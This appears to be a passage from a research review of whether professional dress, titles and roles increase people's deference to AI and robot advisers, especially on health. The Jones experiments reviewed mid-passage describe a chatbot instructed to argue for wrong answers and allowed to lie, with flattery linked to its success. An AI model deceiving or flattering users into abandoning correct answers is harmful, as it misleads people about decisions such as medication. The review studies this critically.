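Studies of what clinicians wear rarely measure whether patients take their medicine. Jiwa, Millett and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of the Presence of Medical Equipment in Images on Viewers’ Perceptions*, showed ten photographs to each of 168 people waiting for prescriptions in Australian pharmacies. Every photograph showed the same man in a casual shirt, with up to five props: a stethoscope, an otoscope (for looking into ears), a reflex hammer, surgical scrubs and a pen. Nobody told the viewers who he was.

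A stethoscope alone multiplied the odds of a higher trustworthiness rating by 2.3. If half of viewers would have rated the man above some point on the scale without it, about 70% would have done so with it. Viewers also rated him more honest and moral, although owning a stethoscope is no evidence of either. Scrubs, the only item of clothing among the props, had no reliable effect on their own, and some viewers apparently did not recognise them.

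Ratings were higher still with three or more props, but this finding is less convincing. Everyone saw the plain photograph first and the one with all five props last, so people could have guessed what the researchers expected, as Jiwa and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons between single props, such as a stethoscope and a pen, are more reliable because viewers saw them at the same stage.

Research on white coats is mixed. Jiwa and colleagues cite studies in which patients preferred a white coat and professional dress, and others in which they were equally satisfied with a doctor in casual or business clothes. Older patients may prefer the coat, while most parents do not expect their child's doctor to wear one. An experiment with 474 viewers found no effect of a white coat on a dietitian.

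The profession matters too. *Perception and Decision-Making in Virtual Telepsychology Spaces and Professionals* (Lobato Rincón, Medina Sánchez and Tovar Bordón, 2025) asked 310 adults to choose between drawings of therapists for a hypothetical mental health app. Younger people tended to choose the formally dressed figures, while those over 50 preferred the casually dressed man, the opposite of what the white-coat research would suggest. The drawings also differed in hairstyle, so clothes may not explain all of the difference. Even so, a designer who puts every health persona in a white coat assumes a general preference that these studies do not support.

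Even a strong preference would not show that patients follow a doctor's advice because of the coat. In surveys, people underestimated the influence of both uniforms and titles. Bickman's students saw nothing special about a guard whom pedestrians obeyed. When Hofling and colleagues described their telephone call to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused the order. Surveys could easily overestimate the influence of stethoscopes, since people risk nothing by calling a man in a photograph trustworthy and a great deal more by taking a drug because he recommends it.

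### What could carry over to an AI

Bickman and Bushman made only small requests of pedestrians. Someone who obeyed gave up some change and avoided an awkward conversation, so obeying may have been the easiest choice even for a person who doubted the uniform. An AI in a role costume might get similar results with small requests, such as asking a visitor to use another entrance. It is a much bigger step to assume that the same costume would persuade someone to stop taking a heart drug.

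Pedestrians also had no time to assess the stranger they were dealing with. A new user of Dr Sarah similarly has little besides the title to judge by. A user who has asked it fifty questions can also judge it by its answers, provided some of its errors were easy to notice.

Refusing an AI should be easier than refusing a person. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of the versions of Milgram's experiment in which an average of 11% of participants went to the end when they could stop without openly confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% when they could not. Closing a chat window requires no confrontation. Refusing a robot guard that blocks a doorway does, and perhaps so does refusing a talking avatar that keeps looking at the user.

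It is less clear whether people will assume that an institution backs an AI's costume, as they apparently did for Bushman's anonymous uniform. Experiments with virtual agents in lab coats offer a more direct test.

The difference between the two groups of nurses is probably the best guide to when a medical persona would do harm. A user who asks about a familiar painkiller, with a pharmacist nearby, is like Rank and Jacobson's nurses and has a good chance of catching a bad dose. Someone alone at night with an unfamiliar prescription is more like Hofling's nurses. The correct dose may be printed on the box, as it was for them, but that helps only if the user trusts the label over the doctor persona.

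## How far people follow machine advice without any professional role

Someone who trusts a doctor persona over the label on a medicine box might have trusted a chatbot with no role just as much. The harm a professional role can add therefore depends on how much wrong advice people would accept from a machine without one.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists first measured people's reliance on machine advice in aviation, where computers were taking over watching the instruments. They described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking other available information. They divided the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt even though other information contradicts it.

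In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) looked for both in a simulated flight task. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them when to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told everyone that the gauges were always right.

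Over 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave false prompts on another six. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it had not flagged, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the false prompts, so *w* in the earlier formula was about 0.65, even though the evidence against the advice was on the same screen.

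Skitka notes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the research, that the students underestimated the aid. They guessed that about 82% of its prompts were right, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the computer does not explain these results. Students who felt the aid had relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

They may have stopped checking because the steering kept them busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. This happened to both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

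Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid made them much worse at the few events where it failed, and in a real cockpit one of those could matter more than all the rest.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. People's accounts of how carefully they check a machine are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

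### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Unlike a fire warning, a language model can explain its answer and cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

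Nearly all of these reversals happened when the doctor thought a citation supported the wrong answer. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations may not have caused this, because doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing could have been more inclined to think a citation supported it.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to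 build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with a different error rate might produce smaller drops.

Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a randomised trial published in September, allowed for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A language model generated diagnostic suggestions during every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some.

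The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with visible AI suggestions and 62.3% without. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion made the same diagnosis their first choice 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a lot of it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

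The gap between agreement and deference was even wider in a trial of AI for lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong output in 93 of 120 cases, but only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Most of the other cases were presumably hard enough that the pathologists would have made mistakes without the AI.

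Doctors sometimes follow AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access evidently left a lot of good advice unused. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, though doctors working with it still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

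### Chatbots that are wrong every time

Laypeople usually know less about a question than these doctors did, and they can talk to a chatbot for as long as they like. Jones and colleagues studied this situation in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again.

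In the first experiment, the researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that it might not always be correct. The helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, the mixed adviser in half of them, and the unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, all three versions disagreed with the participant on a question the participant had been unsure about. Participants saw the right answer after every conversation.

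In the fifth disagreement, participants sided with the helpful adviser 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. Because participants had been so unsure, about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, it is striking that most people sided with an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row.

The second experiment was the same except that nobody told participants the right answers. The three advisers then did about equally well, at 90%, 88% and 89%, even though the unhelpful adviser gave four wrong answers.

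Acceptance also changed systematically over the rounds, but only when participants got feedback. The helpful adviser's success in disagreements then rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth, while the mixed adviser's fell from 77% to 54% and the unhelpful adviser's from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they learn of errors. Participants without feedback resisted some false claims on questions they felt sure about, but they didn't become warier of the adviser afterwards.

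The third experiment, with 420 students, measured misplaced deference most directly. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint that presented the wrong answer as correct. The table shows the share of students who gave up the right answer, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

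| Form of advice | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so students without feedback again failed to distinguish a good record from a terrible one. Feedback helped students reject an adviser that had always been wrong, but it also made them more likely to follow the first mistake of an adviser that had always been right.

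Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint, at 42% against 17% overall. The hint was labeled "LLM Assistant", so it should have been more persuasive if the machine heuristic were enough to make people defer. Much of the chatbot's influence seems to have come from its arguments. This may also help explain why Berger and colleagues found people so reluctant to switch to correct AI advice, if much of that advice came without a conversation.

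In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first round, they followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 50%. By the last round, they followed an AI with a perfect record 90% of the time and one with a mixed record 55%. The record made little difference for human advisers, at 51% for a perfect one and 45% for a mixed one.

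When the adviser argued for a false answer in that last round, the AI succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%. For true answers, the figures were 78% and 65%. People's *d′*, a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, was about 0.44 with the AI and 0.83 with humans. This suggests that they were worse at judging the AI's advice, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The AI did not need to pass as a person, since 94% of the people it advised correctly identified it as an AI. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, so the experiment does not show that people prefer a chatbot to an expert such as a doctor.

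Jones and colleagues also examined what the advisers said. The AI rarely appealed to authority, and doing so was associated with less success, though this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for its other tactics. Flattery was associated with more success. The researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, however, so advisers may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

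These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead someone. The advisers were trying to persuade, while most chatbot errors are accidental. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had less reason to check the advice than a person deciding about their own medicine.

### Trusting one way and acting another

Participants in the first of these experiments rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still accepted its answer 61% of the time. In the second, participants realised that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but were no more likely to follow it.

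*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in trust but no difference in behaviour. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it was one.

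People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a person (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40). This was still true after excluding those who doubted that their human adviser was human.

One reason may be that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same donation when they named one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average). The AI also affirmed what the participant was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that endorses people's plans has little chance to change them, however much people trust it, so the result does not show that people would ignore an AI that contradicted them.

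In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), many people reversed a decision after an AI argued against it. The 407 participants, all in the UK, read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and decided whether to approve a risk budget that experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had approved the budget, between 54% and 60% now rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

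The versions differed in two persona features. A warm assistant used greetings, praise and emojis, and a contextualised one explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Each feature alone made the assistant about seven points less effective, on a 100-point scale, at lowering confidence in the experts. With both, it did about as well as the plain version. Neither feature detectably changed the decision about the budget, so measuring only confidence would have given a misleading picture of how the persona affected reliance.

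Participants who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge its arguments, or may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it. They did not test either explanation. They measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with AI, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence.

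The scenario had no right answer, so following the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. The experts had no chance to reply, and no group reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant. Still, many people sided against the human experts and with an assistant that had no professional title.

This gap matters when reading surveys of public trust. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults on how far they trusted information from different sources. For health, 66.9% trusted language models at least somewhat, including 18.0% who trusted them very much. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more. Trust in the whole population may be lower, because the sample came from an online panel and 92.7% had used a language model, a higher share than in other recent surveys.

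### How much a costume could add

Users who are unsure of the answer and have no way to find out may already accept a plain chatbot's position almost every time. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, such users did so about 89% of the time, so a title could have added at most 11 percentage points. Under Chaiken's theory, these are also the users a title should influence most. An experiment comparing Dr Sarah with a nameless chatbot on very hard questions could easily find no difference, even if the title would matter on easier ones.

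A title could increase deference more among users who know the right answer. A chatbot with no title and a record of constant errors talked 48% of confident students out of the right answer, leaving 52% whom a title might sway. The potential increase is larger still when the advice is a single line without reasons, so a "Dr" might add more to a short notification than to a long conversation. The UK survey also suggests that a title could increase deference, since people who trust experts more than language models might trust a language model more if it looked like an expert.

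But even a costume with a sizeable effect would account for only part of the harm. If one raised the share of people misled from 48% to 58%, removing it would spare ten people in every hundred, and the plain chatbot would still mislead 48. Telling students the right answers had a larger effect, cutting the share misled by the same adviser from 48% to 21%. Outside an experiment, people who ask a chatbot about a dose seldom learn the right answer afterwards.

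## Experiments with virtual agents and robots in professional dress or roles

A plain chatbot can already persuade many confident people to abandon the right answer. To test whether a doctor's coat makes this worse, researchers can put one on an animated character and keep everything else the same, including its words, gestures and tone of voice. Most characters in these experiments recited a script, so they were not AI in today's sense, but the script ensured that every viewer heard the same advice.

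### White coats on screen

The largest test of a white coat found a small effect on opinions. Tohyama, Momosaki and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Avatar Appearance on the Persuasiveness of a Short Video*, showed 309 people in Japan a two-minute video in which an avatar encouraged them to exercise, for example by taking the stairs. The avatar wore a white coat for some viewers and a hoodie for others. On a scale from 9 to 63, viewers rated the video's persuasiveness at 40.79 with the coat and 38.48 with the hoodie, a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. If you picked one viewer from each group at random, the one who saw the coat would have given the higher rating about 56% of the time.

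The result was barely statistically significant, and the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 4.6 points. Viewers also found the avatar more acceptable in a coat (28.29 against 25.30, on a scale from 5 to 50), but they were not detectably more confident with the coat that they would exercise when tired or busy.

The coat's effect depended heavily on the viewer's experience with avatars. The participants who regularly watched avatar streamers or used avatars in games, about half of the sample, rated persuasiveness at 42.03 with the coat and 35.40 with the hoodie. Everyone else rated the hoodie slightly higher (41.59 against 39.71), though that difference was not significant. This is the opposite of what you would expect if familiarity with avatars taught people to ignore their clothes.

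Most of this contrast comes from the hoodie. Experienced viewers rated the avatar in the hoodie about six points lower than other viewers did, but the avatar in the coat only about two points higher. The hoodie may have reminded them of an entertainer, in which case the coat might have a smaller advantage over a neutral outfit.

Nearly two-thirds of the participants worked or studied in healthcare, so they probably didn't need a doctor's authority to believe that exercise is good for them. The video also never identified the avatar as a doctor, which Tohyama and colleagues think may have lowered the avatar's ratings.

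An earlier experiment found no effect, but it was too small to provide much evidence. Zalake, Woodward and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Impact of Virtual Human's Appearance on Users' Trust Levels*, showed 12 students a video about coping with stress. Average trust was 51.17 out of 85 among the six who saw a lab coat and 53.00 among the six who saw a button-down shirt. With groups this small, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the coat changed trust by more than 20 points. The students who saw the shirt also happened to be more trusting in general. The researchers learned from talking to the students afterwards that the difference in clothing had made little impression on them, because the shirt already looked professional enough.

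People express much stronger preferences when they see both outfits. In *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, Ozono, Schindler and colleagues (2025) showed 66 people from Japan, Germany, Egypt and Russia still images of 12 avatars, six in lab coats and six in T-shirts, and asked how willing they would be to accept health advice from each one. In all four national groups, every avatar in a coat ranked above every avatar in a T-shirt.

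The method probably explains part of this lopsided result. People who rate similar avatars in a coat and in a T-shirt can guess what the researchers are interested in, and they have little else to judge by because the avatars neither move nor speak. The p-values also overstate the certainty. The paper reports a value of roughly one in eight million for the German group, but with 11 people this kind of test cannot produce a value below about one in a thousand. The analysis must have treated several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people.

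The coats also made the avatars look older. On average, Egyptian participants guessed that the Asian man was 28 in a coat and 19 in a T-shirt. Participants in all four groups said they trusted older-looking avatars more, so apparent age may explain some of the coat's appeal. It can't explain all of it, because the Japanese participants' favourite was the youngest-looking of the avatars in coats.

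These ratings fit research on human doctors. For example, in *The impact of how physicians self‐present* (Meltser and Markowitz, 2026), students rated physicians in white coats as warmer and more competent. However, none of the three avatar experiments measured whether anyone acted on the advice.

### Clothes that fit the subject

In *Do a pedagogical agent's clothing and an animated video's setting affect learning?*, Decker and Merkt (2023) tested ordinary work clothes, which have less prestige than white coats. They made a 19-minute video in which an animated man explained woodwork. He wore either brown dungarees or a white shirt with grey trousers, and stood in either a workshop or a living room. The 200 German-speaking viewers thought the dungarees suited the topic much better, but the clothes made no significant difference to how they rated the man's expertise or the video's professionalism.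 On a 20-question test, viewers averaged 13.86 after seeing the dungarees and 13.65 after the shirt.

Viewers did find the man more credible in dungarees, rating him 4.55 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale. This difference, about 0.38 standard deviations, is larger than the white coat's effect on persuasiveness, but the evidence for it is weaker. Decker and Merkt registered predictions about expertise, professionalism and learning in advance, whereas credibility was one of nine further ratings. If those nine ratings were unrelated, at least one would show a difference this strong by chance about 6% of the time.

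Clothes may still affect what people believe, even though the test scores were equal. Like Hovland and Weiss's students, a viewer could remember what the man in the shirt said about glue without believing it.

The shirt was also a weak comparison, since viewers considered it moderately suitable and formal clothes may themselves suggest some expertise. Decker and Merkt propose testing something clearly out of place, such as a white coat or a police uniform in a woodwork video. That would help show whether a costume lends authority outside its own field, as when a chatbot that looks like a doctor gives tax advice.

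The workshop background didn't help overall either. When the man wore dungarees, viewers scored slightly lower if he stood in the workshop (13.14) than in the living room (14.58). Decker and Merkt suspect that seeing a craftsman surrounded by tools made people expect a practical demonstration, which they didn't get. This fits the idea that a professional role can disappoint people by raising their expectations, but the effect was small and needs replication.

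Decker and Merkt describe earlier research with mixed results. In one experiment, people judged an agent more competent in a nurse's or military outfit than in casual clothes, but they saw only still pictures. In a virtual museum, an agent that looked like a museum guide helped people learn more than one that looked like an astronaut. In a later museum experiment, agents seemed to hinder the learning of facts, even when one wore a guide's outfit. In another study, participants thought a character with a mohawk knew more about punk rock than a neat-haired scientist did, but rated their knowledge of nanotechnology almost equally.

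*Optimizing appreciation and persuasion* also reports a preference for agents whose appearance matched the topic, based on an online experiment in which 732 older adults saw one of three agents paired with one of three health topics. Some participants in Ozono and colleagues' study similarly thought the avatars in T-shirts could pass for gym trainers and give professional health advice. A designer who replaces a white coat with sportswear may therefore just be swapping one role costume for another.

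### When users ask for a white coat

Users sometimes ask designers to put a health persona in a white coat. In *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant*, Vilaro, Wilson-Howard and colleagues (2021) developed an animated assistant to promote colorectal cancer screening, with feedback from 53 Black women aged about 50 to 73. The women found the scrubs in the first drawings unprofessional and the business-casual clothes that replaced them too casual, so the designers added a white coat. According to the paper, changes such as the coat, a name badge and a different apparent age made the assistant seem more expert.

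The questionnaires do not show that the coat made the assistant look more like an expert. Women rated their agreement with the statement "The virtual human looked like an expert" from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The median was 3 both before and after the designers added the coat. It improved to 2 only in the next version, when they changed the assistant's hairstyle, gave it jewellery and a smile, and made its movements more natural. That improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

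The samples were too small to rule out an effect of the coat, since only 11 women tested the version without it and eight tested the first version with it. The designers also removed the assistant's grey hair when they added the coat. Some women had thought an older assistant might have outdated knowledge, so looking younger could have raised or lowered its apparent expertise.

A parallel project had the same difficulty. Wilson-Howard, Vilaro and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Credible Virtual Clinician Promoting Colorectal Cancer Screening*, worked with 25 Black men on a male character called ALEX. Two asked for a white coat, and one of them thought this might be because he had worked in a hospital. The designers gave ALEX a lab coat, name tag and stethoscope, but also a new voice, a redrawn face and a more realistic clinic. The next group still complained that his lips did not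 match his words, and one man stopped watching and read the subtitles instead.

The men who saw the final version liked ALEX much more, and one said, "I could talk to him better than I can a live doctor." By then the designers had improved the animation and added an introductory video by a real doctor, so we can't tell how much the coat contributed to the men's approval. The real doctor may have mattered too. Another participant had said he would click on such a tool if it came from the hospital where his own doctors worked, which fits the legitimacy account.

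Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, built a hospital avatar that wore the hospital's nurse uniform and used the language model GPT-4o to answer questions using the hospital's own brochures. After watching two short recordings of the avatar, 165 people over 40 rated how much each of five features contributed to their trust, from 0 to 6. The uniform scored lowest at 3.43, behind the hospital logo (3.52), the use of the brochures (3.89), the hospital background (4.01) and the on-screen text of the answers (4.42).

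Participants who rated the uniform above the midpoint may have been right that it helped, but they never saw the avatar without it. People may judge the influence of a nurse's uniform on a screen no better than Bickman's students judged the influence of a guard's uniform.

A request for a white coat is weak evidence that the coat would change what a person does. Someone may want a medical character to look the part and still judge its advice on other grounds. Asking about clothes also draws attention to them. The students in Zalake and colleagues' study each saw one outfit and barely noticed it, while the participants in Ozono and colleagues' study saw both and strongly preferred the coat. Most health app users are more like the students because they see only one persona.

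People can also be wrong about what persuades them. In Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues' *Is Two Better than One?* (2018), virtual agents recommended invented films. Participants said the agents were more persuasive when the agents spoke to them directly, but a measure of actual change showed a larger effect when participants watched one agent try to persuade another.

In the same experiment, agents designed as authorities were more persuasive than agents designed as peers. The authorities looked to be in their late forties, dressed formally, frowned, pointed and cited a newspaper's film critic. The peers looked like students, smiled often and mentioned something they had heard on the radio. The result shows that an expert's appearance and behavior together can influence people, but not how much the clothes contributed. The participants were also choosing entertainment, so following the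 expert was unlikely to be a mistake.

### Robots with authority

Experiments with robots come closer to measuring deference because they more often record what people do. In Saunderson and Nejat's *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), the humanoid robot Pepper tried to persuade people to change their answers on difficult attention and memory tasks. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* reports that 32 volunteers took part. Pepper played the researcher running the experiment for some volunteers, while for others Saunderson was the researcher and Pepper helped them with their tasks.

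Pepper was less persuasive as the researcher. According to the University of Toronto's account, men seemed particularly averse to the authoritative version. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or a threat to their autonomy. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it imposed penalties for wrong ones.

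Another difference between the two versions could explain the result. The volunteers dealt with both Pepper and a human researcher when Pepper was a helper, but only with Pepper when it was the researcher. The human's involvement may have made Pepper's suggestions seem more trustworthy, just as a real doctor's introduction may have helped ALEX. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a person introduce Pepper as the one in charge.

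Pepper's authority came from its position, not from a costume or medical expertise, so the result applies more to a robot guard than to an avatar in a white coat.

Other experiments with robots have produced different results on authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) summarises several of them. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put each participant in a team with a person and a robot, and whichever teammate had authority was more influential. Rank can evidently increase a robot's influence in some settings. Perhaps people accept a robot's rank more easily when a person is present whose position makes sense of it, but these experiments were not designed to test that.

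A robot in charge may get less obedience than a person would. Cormier and colleagues had either a robot or a human experimenter tell people to carry on with a tedious computer task, and people protested significantly more to the robot. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them. These results suggest that Milgram's or Bickman's figures would overstate how much obedience a robot in the same role would get. They don't show whether people would have obeyed the robot less without its role, which is the comparison needed to judge the effect of a role costume.

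Research on robot security guards also leaves the effect of the uniform untested. Agrawal and Williams found that people complied more often with a robot guard if they perceived it as more humanlike. But McClurg reports that other researchers varied how humanlike a robot was and found no significant effect on compliance. Testing the uniform's effect would require comparing the same robot giving the same order with and without a uniform.

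In *Designing Robot Identity*, Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024) designed outfits for robots in the roles of medical professional and hotel receptionist, and found that clothing and voice could reliably establish a robot's perceived gender. They also describe an experiment with a robot called Olivia, in which people accepted a masculine version more readily for security work and a feminine version more readily for healthcare. If a nurse's uniform makes a robot seem feminine, some of its effect on patients may come from gender stereotypes rather than respect for nurses' expertise. Researchers who vary only the uniform would still need to measure perceived gender to separate these two effects.

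### From ratings to behaviour

The table lists the studies that varied dress or formal authority, or asked specifically about a uniform. It leaves out the film experiment because the agents' age, clothes and manner changed together.

| Study | People | Agent and task | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tohyama and colleagues | 309 | Avatar in white coat or hoodie, exercise video | Rated persuasiveness, 9 to 63 | 40.8 with coat, 38.5 with hoodie |
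| Zalake and colleagues | 12 | Virtual human in lab coat or shirt, stress video | Rated trust, out of 85 | 51.2 with coat, 53.0 with shirt; not significant |
| Ozono and colleagues | 66 | Avatars in coats and T-shirts, still images | Stated willingness to accept advice | Coats higher in all four nationalities |
| Decker and Merkt | 200 | Animated man in dungarees or shirt, woodwork video | Test score, out of 20 | 13.9 with dungarees, 13.7 with shirt; not significant |
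| Vilaro and colleagues | 19 | Health assistant before and after adding a coat | "Looked like an expert", 1 (best) to 5 | Median 3 both times |
| Boumans and colleagues | 165 | Hospital avatar, always in nurse uniform | Rated contribution to trust, 0 to 6 | 3.4, the lowest of five features |
| Saunderson and Nejat | 32 | Robot as researcher or helper, memory and attention tasks | Influence on people's answers | Less persuasive as researcher |

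Only one of the seven studies, the experiment with Pepper, measured reliance. Decker and Merkt measured learning, and the other five mainly used ratings, although Zalake and colleagues also tracked where people looked. None of the six studies with on-screen agents tested whether people would accept wrong advice. The published results for Pepper give its overall influence without separating good suggestions from bad ones. Nobody can therefore use the seven studies to compare how much wrong advice people follow from agents with and without a costume.

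We can still make a rough guess at the size of the effect. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' always-wrong AI misled 48% of confident students. If a white coat increased acceptance by 0.23 standard deviations, as much as it increased rated persuasiveness in Tohyama and colleagues' study, the share misled would rise to about 57%.

That estimate is probably too high, because ratings only loosely predict behaviour. Scaling the shift down by the correlation of 0.425 from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives about 52%. On these assumptions, the coat would mislead between four and nine more people in every hundred. This guess combines results from an exercise video and a quiz, so it only suggests what size of effect is plausible.

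An experiment would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point increase, and about 2,500 for the four-point increase. The largest experiment in the table had about 155 per group. Even if its researchers had measured how many people followed wrong advice, they could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

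*Improving User Experience of Virtual Health Assistants*, a 2021 review of experiments, called the research "piecemeal" and found enough evidence to draw conclusions about only a few design features. About half of the studies were about how the assistants talked and related to users.

More recent work has not filled the gap. Boumans and colleagues' avatar is the only agent in the table that runs on a language model, and participants watched recordings of it instead of talking to it. In Hallmann, Peperkorn and colleagues' *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual Therapist Character Types* (2026), 40 people did talk to a virtual therapist, but a human operator chose its replies from a script. The therapist appeared as a realistic woman, a stylised woman, a cat or a robot, and these forms made no significant difference to trust or willingness to share information. The researchers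 did not vary its clothes. If a therapist's form really has so little effect on trust, a white coat may not have much effect either, though a sample of 40 could have missed a moderate difference.

A costume could influence users more when a modern agent wears it than it did with these older characters. ALEX's coat couldn't make up for lips that moved out of time with his words, and a fluent agent gives users fewer reminders that its costume is only a costume. But a fluent agent can also argue its case and answer objections, so a coat might add little. To find out, researchers would have to let people talk to the same language-model agent with and without the coat, and have it give some of them wrong advice.

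## Experiments with professional titles and specialist labels on chatbots

A title is much easier to test than a coat, because researchers only have to change a few words. They have tested titles and labels on thousands of people, mostly by asking for ratings. Much of the apparent contradiction in their results comes from differences in what they compared each label with.

### An AI nurse and ChatGPT

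*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found no overall benefit from a specialist label in an experiment with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which one fictional person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, another whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and a third whether to freeze her eggs.

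Some participants received advice from Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse replying through an online patient portal. Others received it from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not built specifically for clinical use. The first two rows of the table cover the cholesterol and chest discomfort conversations.

| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
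|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

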